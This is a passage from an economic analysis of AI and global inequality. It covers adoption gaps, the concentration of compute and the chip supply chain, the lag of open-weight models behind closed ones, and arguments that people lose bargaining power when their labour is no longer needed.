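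Korinek and Stiglitz fear that the route South Korea and Taiwan took, from cheap labour to more complicated exports, is closing. It has been open for about half a century, a quarter of the time since the Industrial Revolution began, and nothing guarantees that it will stay open. They think China has already moved far enough along it to be among the winners. The timing would be worst for Africa, which Alonso and colleagues expected to supply more than half of the growth in the world's labour force by 2030. Korinek and Stiglitz stress how uncertain this is and describe a benign alternative in which AI assists workers rather than replacing them.

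Other critics worried more about data than wages. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argued that technology companies treat the records of people's lives as a free resource, much as colonial powers treated land. They called this "data colonialism". As in dependency theory, countries export raw material and buy back finished products. Unlike land or raw materials, data can be copied, which weakens the comparison. A country whose citizens' messages helped train a foreign model still has the messages but lacks the compute and engineers to use them. Speakers of smaller languages have nearly the opposite problem, because AI companies have too little of their text. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use of AI in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where such languages dominate, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

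### Who uses AI

The broadest figures on use also come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of working-age people in each country who used a generative AI product during a given period (Microsoft, 2026). It adjusts anonymised records from its own products for differences between countries in devices, operating systems and internet access. The estimates are probably least reliable where people mostly use phones. Someone who tried a chatbot once also counts as much as someone who works with one all day.

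Microsoft (2026) updated the series for the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figures below are from IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September release. Microsoft uses "Global North" and "Global South" to mean, roughly, richer and poorer countries.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North as a multiple of South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
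| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and wrote that use in the North grew nearly twice as fast in the second half of 2025. That is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but relative to each group's starting level, growth was almost identical (7.9 per cent against 7.6). The ratio of Northern to Southern use barely changes over the whole table. When two groups grow at the same rate from different starting points, the gap in percentage points widens until the leading group runs out of new users. One would expect these figures early on whether or not the South later caught up.

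The ranking of countries by AI use shows that use is a poor measure of power. In the second quarter of 2026 the United States was only 21st, at 33.0 per cent, while the United Arab Emirates was above 70 per cent and Singapore was at 64.3 per cent. The heaviest users are wealthy customers of other countries' AI. They may benefit most from it, but they would also have the most to lose if a supplier cut them off.

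Anthropic's data show a steeper divide, though they cover only Claude, which the company doesn't offer in China. In September 2025 Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of population. Singapore used 4.6 times as much as its population would suggest, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times, so use per person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. By February 2026 the 20 heaviest-using countries accounted for 48 per cent of use adjusted for population, up from 45 per cent. Within the United States the gap was closing. The top five states' share fell from 30 to 24 per cent in six months, and Anthropic estimates that at this rate all states would reach roughly equal use in five to nine years. American states share a language, a currency and a payment system, which may be why the technology spreads more easily between them than between countries.

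Income explains much of the difference, though less than the IMF model implies. Anthropic found that, across countries, 1 per cent higher GDP per head goes with 0.7 per cent more use of Claude per person. A country with ten times the GDP per head would use it about five times as much per person. If AI were an easy replacement for labour, its use should rise faster than wages, as the use of factory robots did. The index counts a request for a recipe the same as a contract that would have taken a lawyer all day, so 0.7 shouldn't be read as a direct estimate of σ. If it were, σ would be below 1, and poor countries in the model would gain proportionally more than rich ones. Still, the finding doesn't support the extreme rows of the model's table.

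Even the link between income and AI use is disputed. Strauss (2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that the link doesn't hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. If that is right, a middle-income government isn't stuck with the level of AI use its country's income implies, and language, schooling or policy may matter more.

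A country's average can also hide who benefits. Fan and Nguyen (2026), at the IMF, used five rounds of Anthropic's data from January 2025 to February 2026 to estimate how much labour cost AI saves in different occupations. In developing economies, virtually all of the estimated savings came from a small group of professionals. A software developer in Lagos may save as much time as one in Berlin, but that does little for the market traders who make up far more of the workforce.

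Early users could also gain an advantage that latecomers find hard to match, though Anthropic's data is only weak evidence that such a head start would be permanent. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, or about 4 points after allowing for the task, model, country and other factors. Anthropic used Claude to judge which conversations had succeeded, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it and dropped out of the comparison. Even if the whole difference came from practice, it would be small and newer users could make it up quickly.

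### From use to income

Nobody has yet measured how much of the income gap between countries AI has caused, and the existing estimates come from models. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the world economy in which countries differ in how many of their industries AI affects, how well prepared they are and how easily they can obtain data and technology. In its projections, AI adds more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access reduce this difference but do not eliminate it.

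In the latest IMF work, *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) are somewhat less pessimistic about how long the divide would last. They find that well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI earlier and immediately grow faster, which opens a gap that is temporary but may last a long time. For a country worried about lock-in, a temporary gap is much better than a permanent one, though that depends on whether its engineers and firms are still there when the gap closes.

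Both models depend heavily on preparedness, which varies widely between countries. The UN Innovation Network's summary of *The Next Great Divergence*, a report that the UN Development Programme published in December 2025, puts AI readiness in Asia and the Pacific above 70 per cent in advanced economies and below 20 per cent in fragile states. These figures describe where countries start, not what they have gained from AI. Models that assume readier countries will gain more can't be independent evidence that those countries do.

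In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) examine readiness more closely. They emphasise a threshold of human capital, the skills people need to learn a new technology and adapt it. For countries below that threshold, they recommend making AI easier to learn and use, rather than only widening access. If they are right, giving every civil servant in Velmark a free subscription would achieve little without people who could redesign the work around it.

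### Why poorer countries might gain most

The strongest evidence against divergence comes from individual workplaces. In the study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, novices gained most, and most of the agents worked in the Philippines. A tool that gives a novice some of an expert's skill should be worth more where experts are rare. Korom and colleagues, working with OpenAI, tested this in Kenyan clinics in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). Over almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without one, though the study did not establish that their patients recovered better.

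*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but rougher result for secondary-school students in Nigeria. Students who spent six weeks in after-school sessions with a chatbot and a teacher scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI than students who did not get a place. The other students had no extra lessons, so part of the gain may have come from more time with a teacher.

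Less-skilled people don't always benefit from AI. Otis and colleagues, in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023), gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp and found no effect on average. Owners who had been doing well improved by roughly 15 per cent, and those who had been struggling did roughly 8 per cent worse. Support agents and nurses get help with a well-defined task, but a struggling shopkeeper has to judge which advice to follow, which requires the kind of skill Imam and Temple think matters most.

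Companies' own examples are harder to evaluate. Anthropic (2026) reports that the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to write its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. It also reports that an International Rescue Committee team in Burkina Faso used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. Both examples are plausible and useful, but Anthropic develops Claude and chose them to illustrate its benefits, and neither had a comparison group.

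Latecomers may also be able to skip stages, as countries without landlines went straight to mobile phones. Alonso and colleagues note that their model leaves this out. Cloud services could spare a country the cost of extensive infrastructure, and new technology could let poor regions trade services globally before they build up manufacturing. But mobile phones still needed masts and electricity. Microsoft estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, which are electricity, an internet connection and a computing device.

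For countries that have the basics, the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools built for particular tasks and adapted to local languages, instead of trying to build frontier models. Such a tool would also be hard for a foreign government to switch off if it ran on a clinic's own computer. It would be good enough wherever a frontier model would do little better, as may be the case for reading clinic registers.

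## How concentrated frontier AI has become since 2022, and whether open models undo it

The owners of frontier models have little power over a clinic that reads its registers with a small tool on its own computer. They have more power over a tax office that needs the best available model, especially if it has few producers to choose from and the free alternatives are much worse. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of capable models has grown from a handful to hundreds, and anyone can download some of the best. Meanwhile, a few American companies have bought a growing share of the chips that run these models.

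### Why so few firms reach the frontier

Training a model costs the same however many people use it. A $1 billion training run costs $10 per user if 100 million people use the model and $1,000 per user if one million do, so a developer with more customers can charge less or spend more on its next model. The same is true of most software, but the effect is weaker for AI because every answer also uses chip time and electricity. Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more of both than chatbots.

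The fixed cost matters more in AI because it keeps growing. At the rate that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, two to three and a half times a year, the price of staying at the frontier multiplies by somewhere between 32 and 525 in five years. The number of firms that can afford it is roughly

$$n=\frac{M}{F}$$

where M is what all customers together pay in a year above the cost of serving them, and F is what one firm must spend in a year to stay at the frontier. Suppose M is $60 billion and F is $6 billion, which leaves room for ten firms. If M then doubles every year while F triples, two years later M is $240 billion, F is $54 billion and only four firms can cover their costs. A booming market can lose producers in this way. Investors can delay the shake-out by paying for losses, and so far they have been willing. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026.

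A newcomer with money still needs chips and electricity. Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI, reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of US GDP, and the worldwide total will be almost $1 trillion. Power takes longer to get than chips. Akimitsu notes that a typical new American power plant now waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two in 2008. This delay helps companies that already have sites with power.

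Some of these companies also work at several layers. Google designs its own AI chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine. This integration can be good for customers. As Akimitsu recounts, the economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a chain of separate monopolies charges more than one integrated monopoly would, because each adds its own margin. But an integrated company can also keep scarce chips from a rival, or give its own model the best place in its products. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the large cloud companies for compute. They are vulnerable because some of those companies train competing models.

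### Who holds how much

The most quoted figure for compute puts 90 per cent of it in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski take it from the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The August 2026 edition, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, credits the number to Epoch AI, which estimated that as of May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15 per cent. (GPUs are the processors that do most AI work.) The figure is therefore the sum of two estimates that are now a year and a half old. The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's clusters by performance. Epoch AI nonetheless thought the shares broadly representative, but it has since retired the dataset.

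The 90 per cent figure also counts machines by location. An American company's data centre in Sweden would count as Swedish, although the US government could put pressure on its owner. Ownership is a better measure of control. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, though Epoch AI's ownership data also miss some chips.

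According to CNAS, American and Chinese companies developed "virtually all" of the top-ranked models on the LMArena leaderboard in July 2026. The claim that the two countries made all of the top 50 is stronger than CNAS's wording. LMArena ranks models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and the answers people prefer may not be the most useful ones for a hospital or a power company.

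Private investment in AI is split even more unevenly than compute. In 2025 it was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford University's AI Index. These figures leave out Chinese state spending, so the true ratio is smaller. Despite this gap in investment, the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to MeriTalk (2026), and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

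| Layer | Leading share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, 99% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML, 100% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Manufacture of the most advanced processors | Taiwan, 92% | 2021 source | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC, 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| AI processors | Nvidia, 86% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
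| Chip-design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, 57% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud services | Top three firms, 63% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| AI compute by location | US, about 75%; China, 15% | May 2025 | Epoch AI |
| AI compute by owner | Five US firms, 71% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Private AI investment | US, $285.9 billion; China, $12.4 billion | 2025 | The Next Web |
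| Frontier models released | China, 48%; US, 41% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

The table's figure for Taiwan is old, so it leaves out any advanced factories that have opened elsewhere since. Nvidia's 86 per cent can't be a share of all AI compute. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* credits Google with around a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that runs on chips Google designed itself. Those chips make up about 19 per cent of the world total, leaving at most 81 per cent for every other designer. The 86 per cent probably refers to chips that firms sell to one another. Nvidia is still dominant, but Google shows that a very large customer can avoid depending on it by designing its own chips.

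### From models down to minerals

The share held by a top firm is hard to compare with the share held by a top three or a top country. Akimitsu's August 2026 paper measures every layer on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of squared shares. He used public data current to July and published his code and a grade for how directly each figure was observed. Where a source grouped small participants together, he left their squares out of the sum, so each result is a minimum.

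The concentration index is about 1,150 for the use of frontier models and 1,410 for cloud services, both below the US threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. It is 2,030 for design software, 4,174 for memory, 8,100 for advanced packaging, 9,804 for gallium and 10,000 for the most advanced lithography. Akimitsu concludes that regulators and the public worry most about the least concentrated layers, and that the most concentrated ones are abroad, where no competition authority can break up a company or block a merger.

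The slope is real, but part of it arises because Akimitsu counts firms at the top of the chain and countries at the bottom. When he counts models by the developer's country instead, the index rises from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026, which is higher than for memory chips. The 2026 figure covers only the 23 models released by July. The full-year shares for 2025, when there were 164 models, imply an index of about 4,000, so concentration by country has grown, but less than the 2026 figure suggests. Cloud services would also score at least 3,969 by country, because the three biggest cloud companies are all American. For Velmark, the top of the chain is therefore much more concentrated than the figure of 1,150 implies.

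Another weakness of the 1,150 figure is that it comes from OpenRouter, a service that sends each request to whichever model the customer picks. No provider had even a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic on 20 July 2026, but people who use such a service like to compare models. The figure leaves out the far larger number of people who open ChatGPT every day out of habit.

Concentration upstream also gives suppliers the power to stop production by refusing to sell, even when their product is a tiny share of the buyer's costs. If gallium made up a thousandth of the cost of a chip, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip only 0.9 per cent more expensive, but a manufacturer that couldn't get any gallium couldn't make the chip at all. China has already used this power, first by requiring export licences for gallium in 2023 and then by banning gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

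This part of the chain would be easier to change than its scores suggest. For every mineral with reported reserves, Akimitsu found that the ore was more widely spread than the refining. China refines 79 per cent of the world's cobalt but has 1.3 per cent of the reserves. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing ore streams could yield five times current production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared. A government willing to pay more could restart production in a few years by adding equipment to existing plants, but there is no similar shortcut to a second ASML.

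### Competition among developers

In a memo leaked in 2023, someone at Google warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning anything that would stop a rival from catching up. The best evidence that the memo was right comes from the OECD, which counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453, and prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 per cent, halving roughly once a year.

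The OECD also tracks what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance a buyer can get at each price. The number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight in three years. A model typically stays there for only a few months before a better or cheaper one displaces it, a much shorter lead than a monopolist would have.

Some of the eight developers on this frontier, however, may compete only for low-priced work, because a modest model counts if nothing better sells at its price. The fall in prices also overstates the savings, because an agent may use many times more computing per task than a chatbot did, so the total bill can rise even when the unit price falls. The OECD itself expects the risks to competition to grow, since control of chips, data and skilled people could let today's leaders shut out newcomers, as happened with search engines and social media.

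Nearly all the leading models still come from the United States or China, so this rivalry makes Velmark more independent only when developers give their models away.

### How far behind the open models are

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. R1 caused a sensation, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. But they think the newer Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

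Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training. Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month gap with the U.S., as quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

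The newest estimate of that gap is from December 2026. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open model's weights were released. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from the summer of 2024, was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind.

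So the gap halved between R1 and K3.1 Pro, but it has hardly changed since Llama 3.1, which came out only six months before R1. The trend depends heavily on the starting date. In The Next Web's figures, the best closed model led the best open one by 0.5 per cent in August 2024, just after Llama 3.1 appeared, and by 3.3 per cent in the 2026 edition of Stanford's index. It is impressive that open models have kept pace with a fast-moving frontier for over two years, but there is little evidence that they are steadily catching up.

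An open model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. By 3 December no other open model had overtaken K3.1 Pro, and its lag had grown from 64 days at release to 93.

Other estimates of the gap are mostly longer. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, put the average at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. CAISI, the US government body that tests AI models, ran its own tests on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI, its British counterpart, measured the gap on cyber tasks, as did Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete.

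| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
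| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The lag tends to be three or four months on broad public indices and six to eight on government or specialised tests. For example, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs. One likely reason for the difference is that developers tune their models to widely quoted tests. A government that wants AI for an unusual task should probably plan on the longer lag.

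The British and American institutes also tested Kimi K3 together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well below the leading closed models and above the best earlier open one. In a simulated 32-step exercise, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for the earlier open model. That puts K3 about a third of the way from the earlier open model to the leading American ones. The institutes ran only a few tests, and they switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Ordinary customers get more restricted versions of the closed models.

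### Why followers keep up

Poorer developers have not fallen further behind every year, even if each generation costs two to three and a half times as much as the last, because it is much cheaper to match a given level of ability than to reach it first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. It scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, released with open weights less than six months later, scored 148.2 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth as many. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap, but with a tenfold difference, the GPT-5 estimate could be well off and Kimi K2.5 would still have taken fewer operations.

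A follower knows from the start that the goal is reachable. It can read what others have published, skip the experiments that failed, and train on the answers of stronger models. F in the earlier formula is therefore enormous for a firm that insists on being first, but perhaps a tenth as large for one willing to arrive some months later. This explains how an industry can have very few leaders and many firms close behind them.

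A buyer who pays more for a frontier model is therefore largely paying to get its capabilities sooner. Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June 2026, came out on 9 June. By 4 November anyone could download a model with a higher score on Raschka's index. If Velmark had lost Fable 5 for good that summer, it would have had to use a weaker model for less than five months.

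Mozilla estimates that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take a skilled person less than eight hours, but only closed models can handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. The underlying measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Mozilla also found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis index, at 60 per cent of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software and has an interest in the comparison, but its estimate of the lag agrees with Epoch AI's. On these figures, the advantage of closed models is small for most office work but large for long, difficult projects and for anything, such as cyber defence, in which an opponent may have the better model.

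### What a download can't guarantee

Running an open model still takes a lot of hardware. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, the model needs 2,800 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip, a common choice for national AI projects, has 140 gigabytes according to CNAS, so a single copy would fill 20 of them, with no memory left for users' work. Compressing the parameters to half a byte would reduce that to ten. A ministry can afford a machine like that, but a country whose hospitals, port and schools all use the model needs a great many, and it has to buy them from the same few suppliers.

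Owning the chips is still much safer than renting a model. If the United States stopped selling to Velmark tomorrow, the machines already in the country would keep working, but Velmark could not add more or replace any that broke. Smaller models also need less hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a good home computer matched the best models from a year earlier or less. A country with almost no compute can therefore have AI as good as last year's best, which is enough for many purposes.

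The more serious worry is that developers will not release the weights of their next models. Meta did more than any other American company to popularise open models, and 14 of the 25 national model projects that disclosed their starting point to CNAS had built on its Llama family. But in April 2026 Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own servers. Alibaba has also kept some of its best models closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Companies give weights away to win users or push down rivals' prices, and those reasons can disappear once they succeed. Governments can also forbid companies from releasing weights, and Woodward and Rogoyski think China might do so if, for example, someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests.

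Developers that stop releasing open models can start again. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that the US government debated banning them and decided against it. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo, which was 175 days behind the frontier. If every Chinese developer had stopped releasing weights at that point, countries outside China would have had to rely on new releases that lag by about six months instead of three. They would also have depended on a single producer state, which open models were supposed to prevent.

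A lag of a few months could also come to matter more. Suppose the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every D months, and open models are L months behind. Then the closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models can take on tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the lag stayed the same while the doubling time fell to two months, closed models could take on tasks 4.6 times as long. With a doubling time of one month, the ratio would be 21, and open models would no longer be nearly as capable as closed ones.

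Nobody knows whether the lag would stay the same. If AI research speeds up because of models that anyone can buy, followers speed up too, and the lag in months should shrink. Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for the leading models. If that continued, open models would draw level in about eleven months, though Epoch AI's general index does not show them converging. The outcome would be very different if the leading developers kept their strongest models to themselves and used them to build the next ones. Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that, with self-improving systems and ever-growing needs for compute and capital, the middle powers "will never be able to catch up".

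That is a forecast about conditions that may not arise, and the record since 2024 gives little support to "never". But Raschka, like most others who measure the lag, compares models that the public can use, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If the gap were widening inside the laboratories, it would appear in the published estimates only after a delay.

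### Signs of rising or falling concentration

Ownership of compute is the clearest indicator, and for now it is becoming more concentrated. The five American companies' share rose by eight percentage points in under two years. If it passed 80 per cent, an independent developer would probably struggle to rent enough capacity. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers still use less than half of all AI compute, but it expects that the top laboratories may take a much larger share within a few years, which would leave less for anyone trying to follow them. The trend could also reverse. Carnegie describes the American lead as fragile, because local opposition and a shortage of grid connections are slowing construction in the United States while the Gulf states offer energy and money.

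The lag of open models in months means little without the speed of progress, and the factor of 1.74 combines the two. If the factor stayed above three for a year, the frontier premium would have grown even if the lag still looked short. If it fell towards one, most of the leverage from withholding a model would be gone. Who releases the weights matters just as much. A strong open model from a third country, trained on chips that neither producer state could withhold, would do more for Velmark than another Chinese model three weeks closer to the frontier.

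Revenue will determine how many developers can stay at the frontier. If it grows more slowly than the cost of training, some of today's frontier developers will merge, sell themselves to a cloud company or stop trying to lead. Further up the supply chain, signs of weakening concentration would include a factory outside TSMC packaging AI chips in large numbers, or aluminium plants in Europe producing gallium. These would be visible years in advance. But if a leading laboratory decided to stop selling its best model and use it only for its own research, outsiders might not find out.

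## The 2025 argument that people lose bargaining power when their work is not needed

A country with its own chips and frontier developers can still leave most of its people dependent on a few owners. Three works from 2025 argue that this could happen once AI can do most jobs, and that it might then be impossible to reverse. The first two start from the view that governments and employers have historically treated ordinary people well partly because they needed them. The third works out how ownership would be divided.

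### Why governments have needed their citizens

People influence institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions' dependence on people may matter more. Governments and companies are staffed by people and funded by what people earn and spend, so they can't neglect them for long. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

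A government that lives on taxes from wages collects more when its people are healthy and educated, so schools partly pay for themselves. If it fights wars with conscripts, it needs them to think the country is worth defending. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance on citizens made states more responsive to them. They also think the need for educated workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

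AI could undo this in stages, without anyone planning it. Companies replace staff because their competitors have, and wages become a smaller part of national income. The government then gets more of its revenue from AI profits and gains less by educating people. Automated surveillance and weapons reduce the government's need for loyal police and soldiers and make revolts easier to prevent. Officials rely on AI to draft laws until few people can understand them. Living standards might rise throughout, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

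*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far, but it is harder to know whether institutions would change as fast as the technology.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would still lack bargaining power if governments taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, which is the usual remedy. People would then depend on the state instead of an employer, and they could not pressure it by withholding their work, as workers can when they strike.

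People whose work is not needed would still have votes, which can give them a lot of influence. Pensioners do little paid work and no military service, but democracies spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. However, pensioners live among officials, judges and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves, and many of whom would refuse to serve a government that cancelled an election. Votes can keep their influence after people lose their wages only if someone is still able to refuse. That could mean people in key posts, or AI systems that obey the constitution rather than whoever is in office.

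### Oil states as a precedent

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) look for a precedent in countries that depend on oil or minerals. These countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. One reason is that a government selling oil needs wells, roads and a port, but gains little from educating people who live far from them.

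Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentives. In their account, large firms will stop hiring junior staff, then lay off existing staff, starting with the most junior. Public revenue will come to depend on AI companies and their suppliers, and spending on everyone else will stop paying for itself. They think nobody in power will have a reason to fund schools, even if parents still want human teachers.

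They also explain why the inequality could last. Today even an investor with billions has to find and win over talented people, which gives someone born with nothing a way to become rich or powerful. If money can buy any number of copies of an AI that is a better scientist or entrepreneur, talent no longer offers that way up, and the families that are rich at that point stay rich.

Oil states vary more than the theory predicts, and resource income alone doesn't determine how a ruler treats people. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per head, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

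Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend according to the threats they face, and Oman's sultan fought a rebellion in his first years. This makes Oman a less reassuring example than it first appears. If he built the clinics because he feared revolt, a ruler whose surveillance made revolt hopeless would not have that reason to build them.

Norway did much better. Its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, and the country is among the richest and most equal in the world. It was a stable democracy with honest officials long before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly high levels of democracy did not. This suggests that an established democracy should cope with AI wealth better than an autocracy.

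But Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its public revenue from oil, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The Norwegian government still needs its people as taxpayers, nurses and soldiers, so we can't infer from Norway's success how a democracy would fare if it hardly needed its people at all. AI could also provide income for longer than oil, because AI doesn't run out.

In another respect, oil is more dangerous than AI. A country's oil stays profitable even without skilful government, while an AI company keeps large profits only if rivals and open models can't match it. If prices keep falling as fast as the OECD found, most of the gains will go to users, and no government will be able to fund itself from AI profits. To tell whether governments are coming to depend on those profits, Drago and Laine suggest tracking corporate taxes as a share of government revenue. That share was 11.5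 per cent in the average OECD country in 2022, and a rise towards the shares that oil states get from oil would be a warning. Velmark could lose tax on wages without gaining any tax on profits, since the profits would arise abroad.

### How much income would go to the owners of capital

National income goes either to workers, as wages, or to the owners of capital, such as buildings, machines, software and companies. American workers have received about 60 per cent of it for over a century. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to accumulate in a few families because rich people save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, extra machines needed workers to run them, so as a country built more machines, the return on each one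 fell and wages rose. This counteracted the accumulation Piketty described, but it would stop happening if machines needed no workers.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily capital replaces labour. Economists often describe production with a constant-elasticity function:

$$Y=\left[aK^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-a)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

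Y is output, K capital and L labour. If K and L both start at 1, then a is capital's initial share of income. When capital and labour each earn what one more unit of them would add to output, their shares follow

$$\frac{\text{capital's share}}{\text{labour's share}}=\frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

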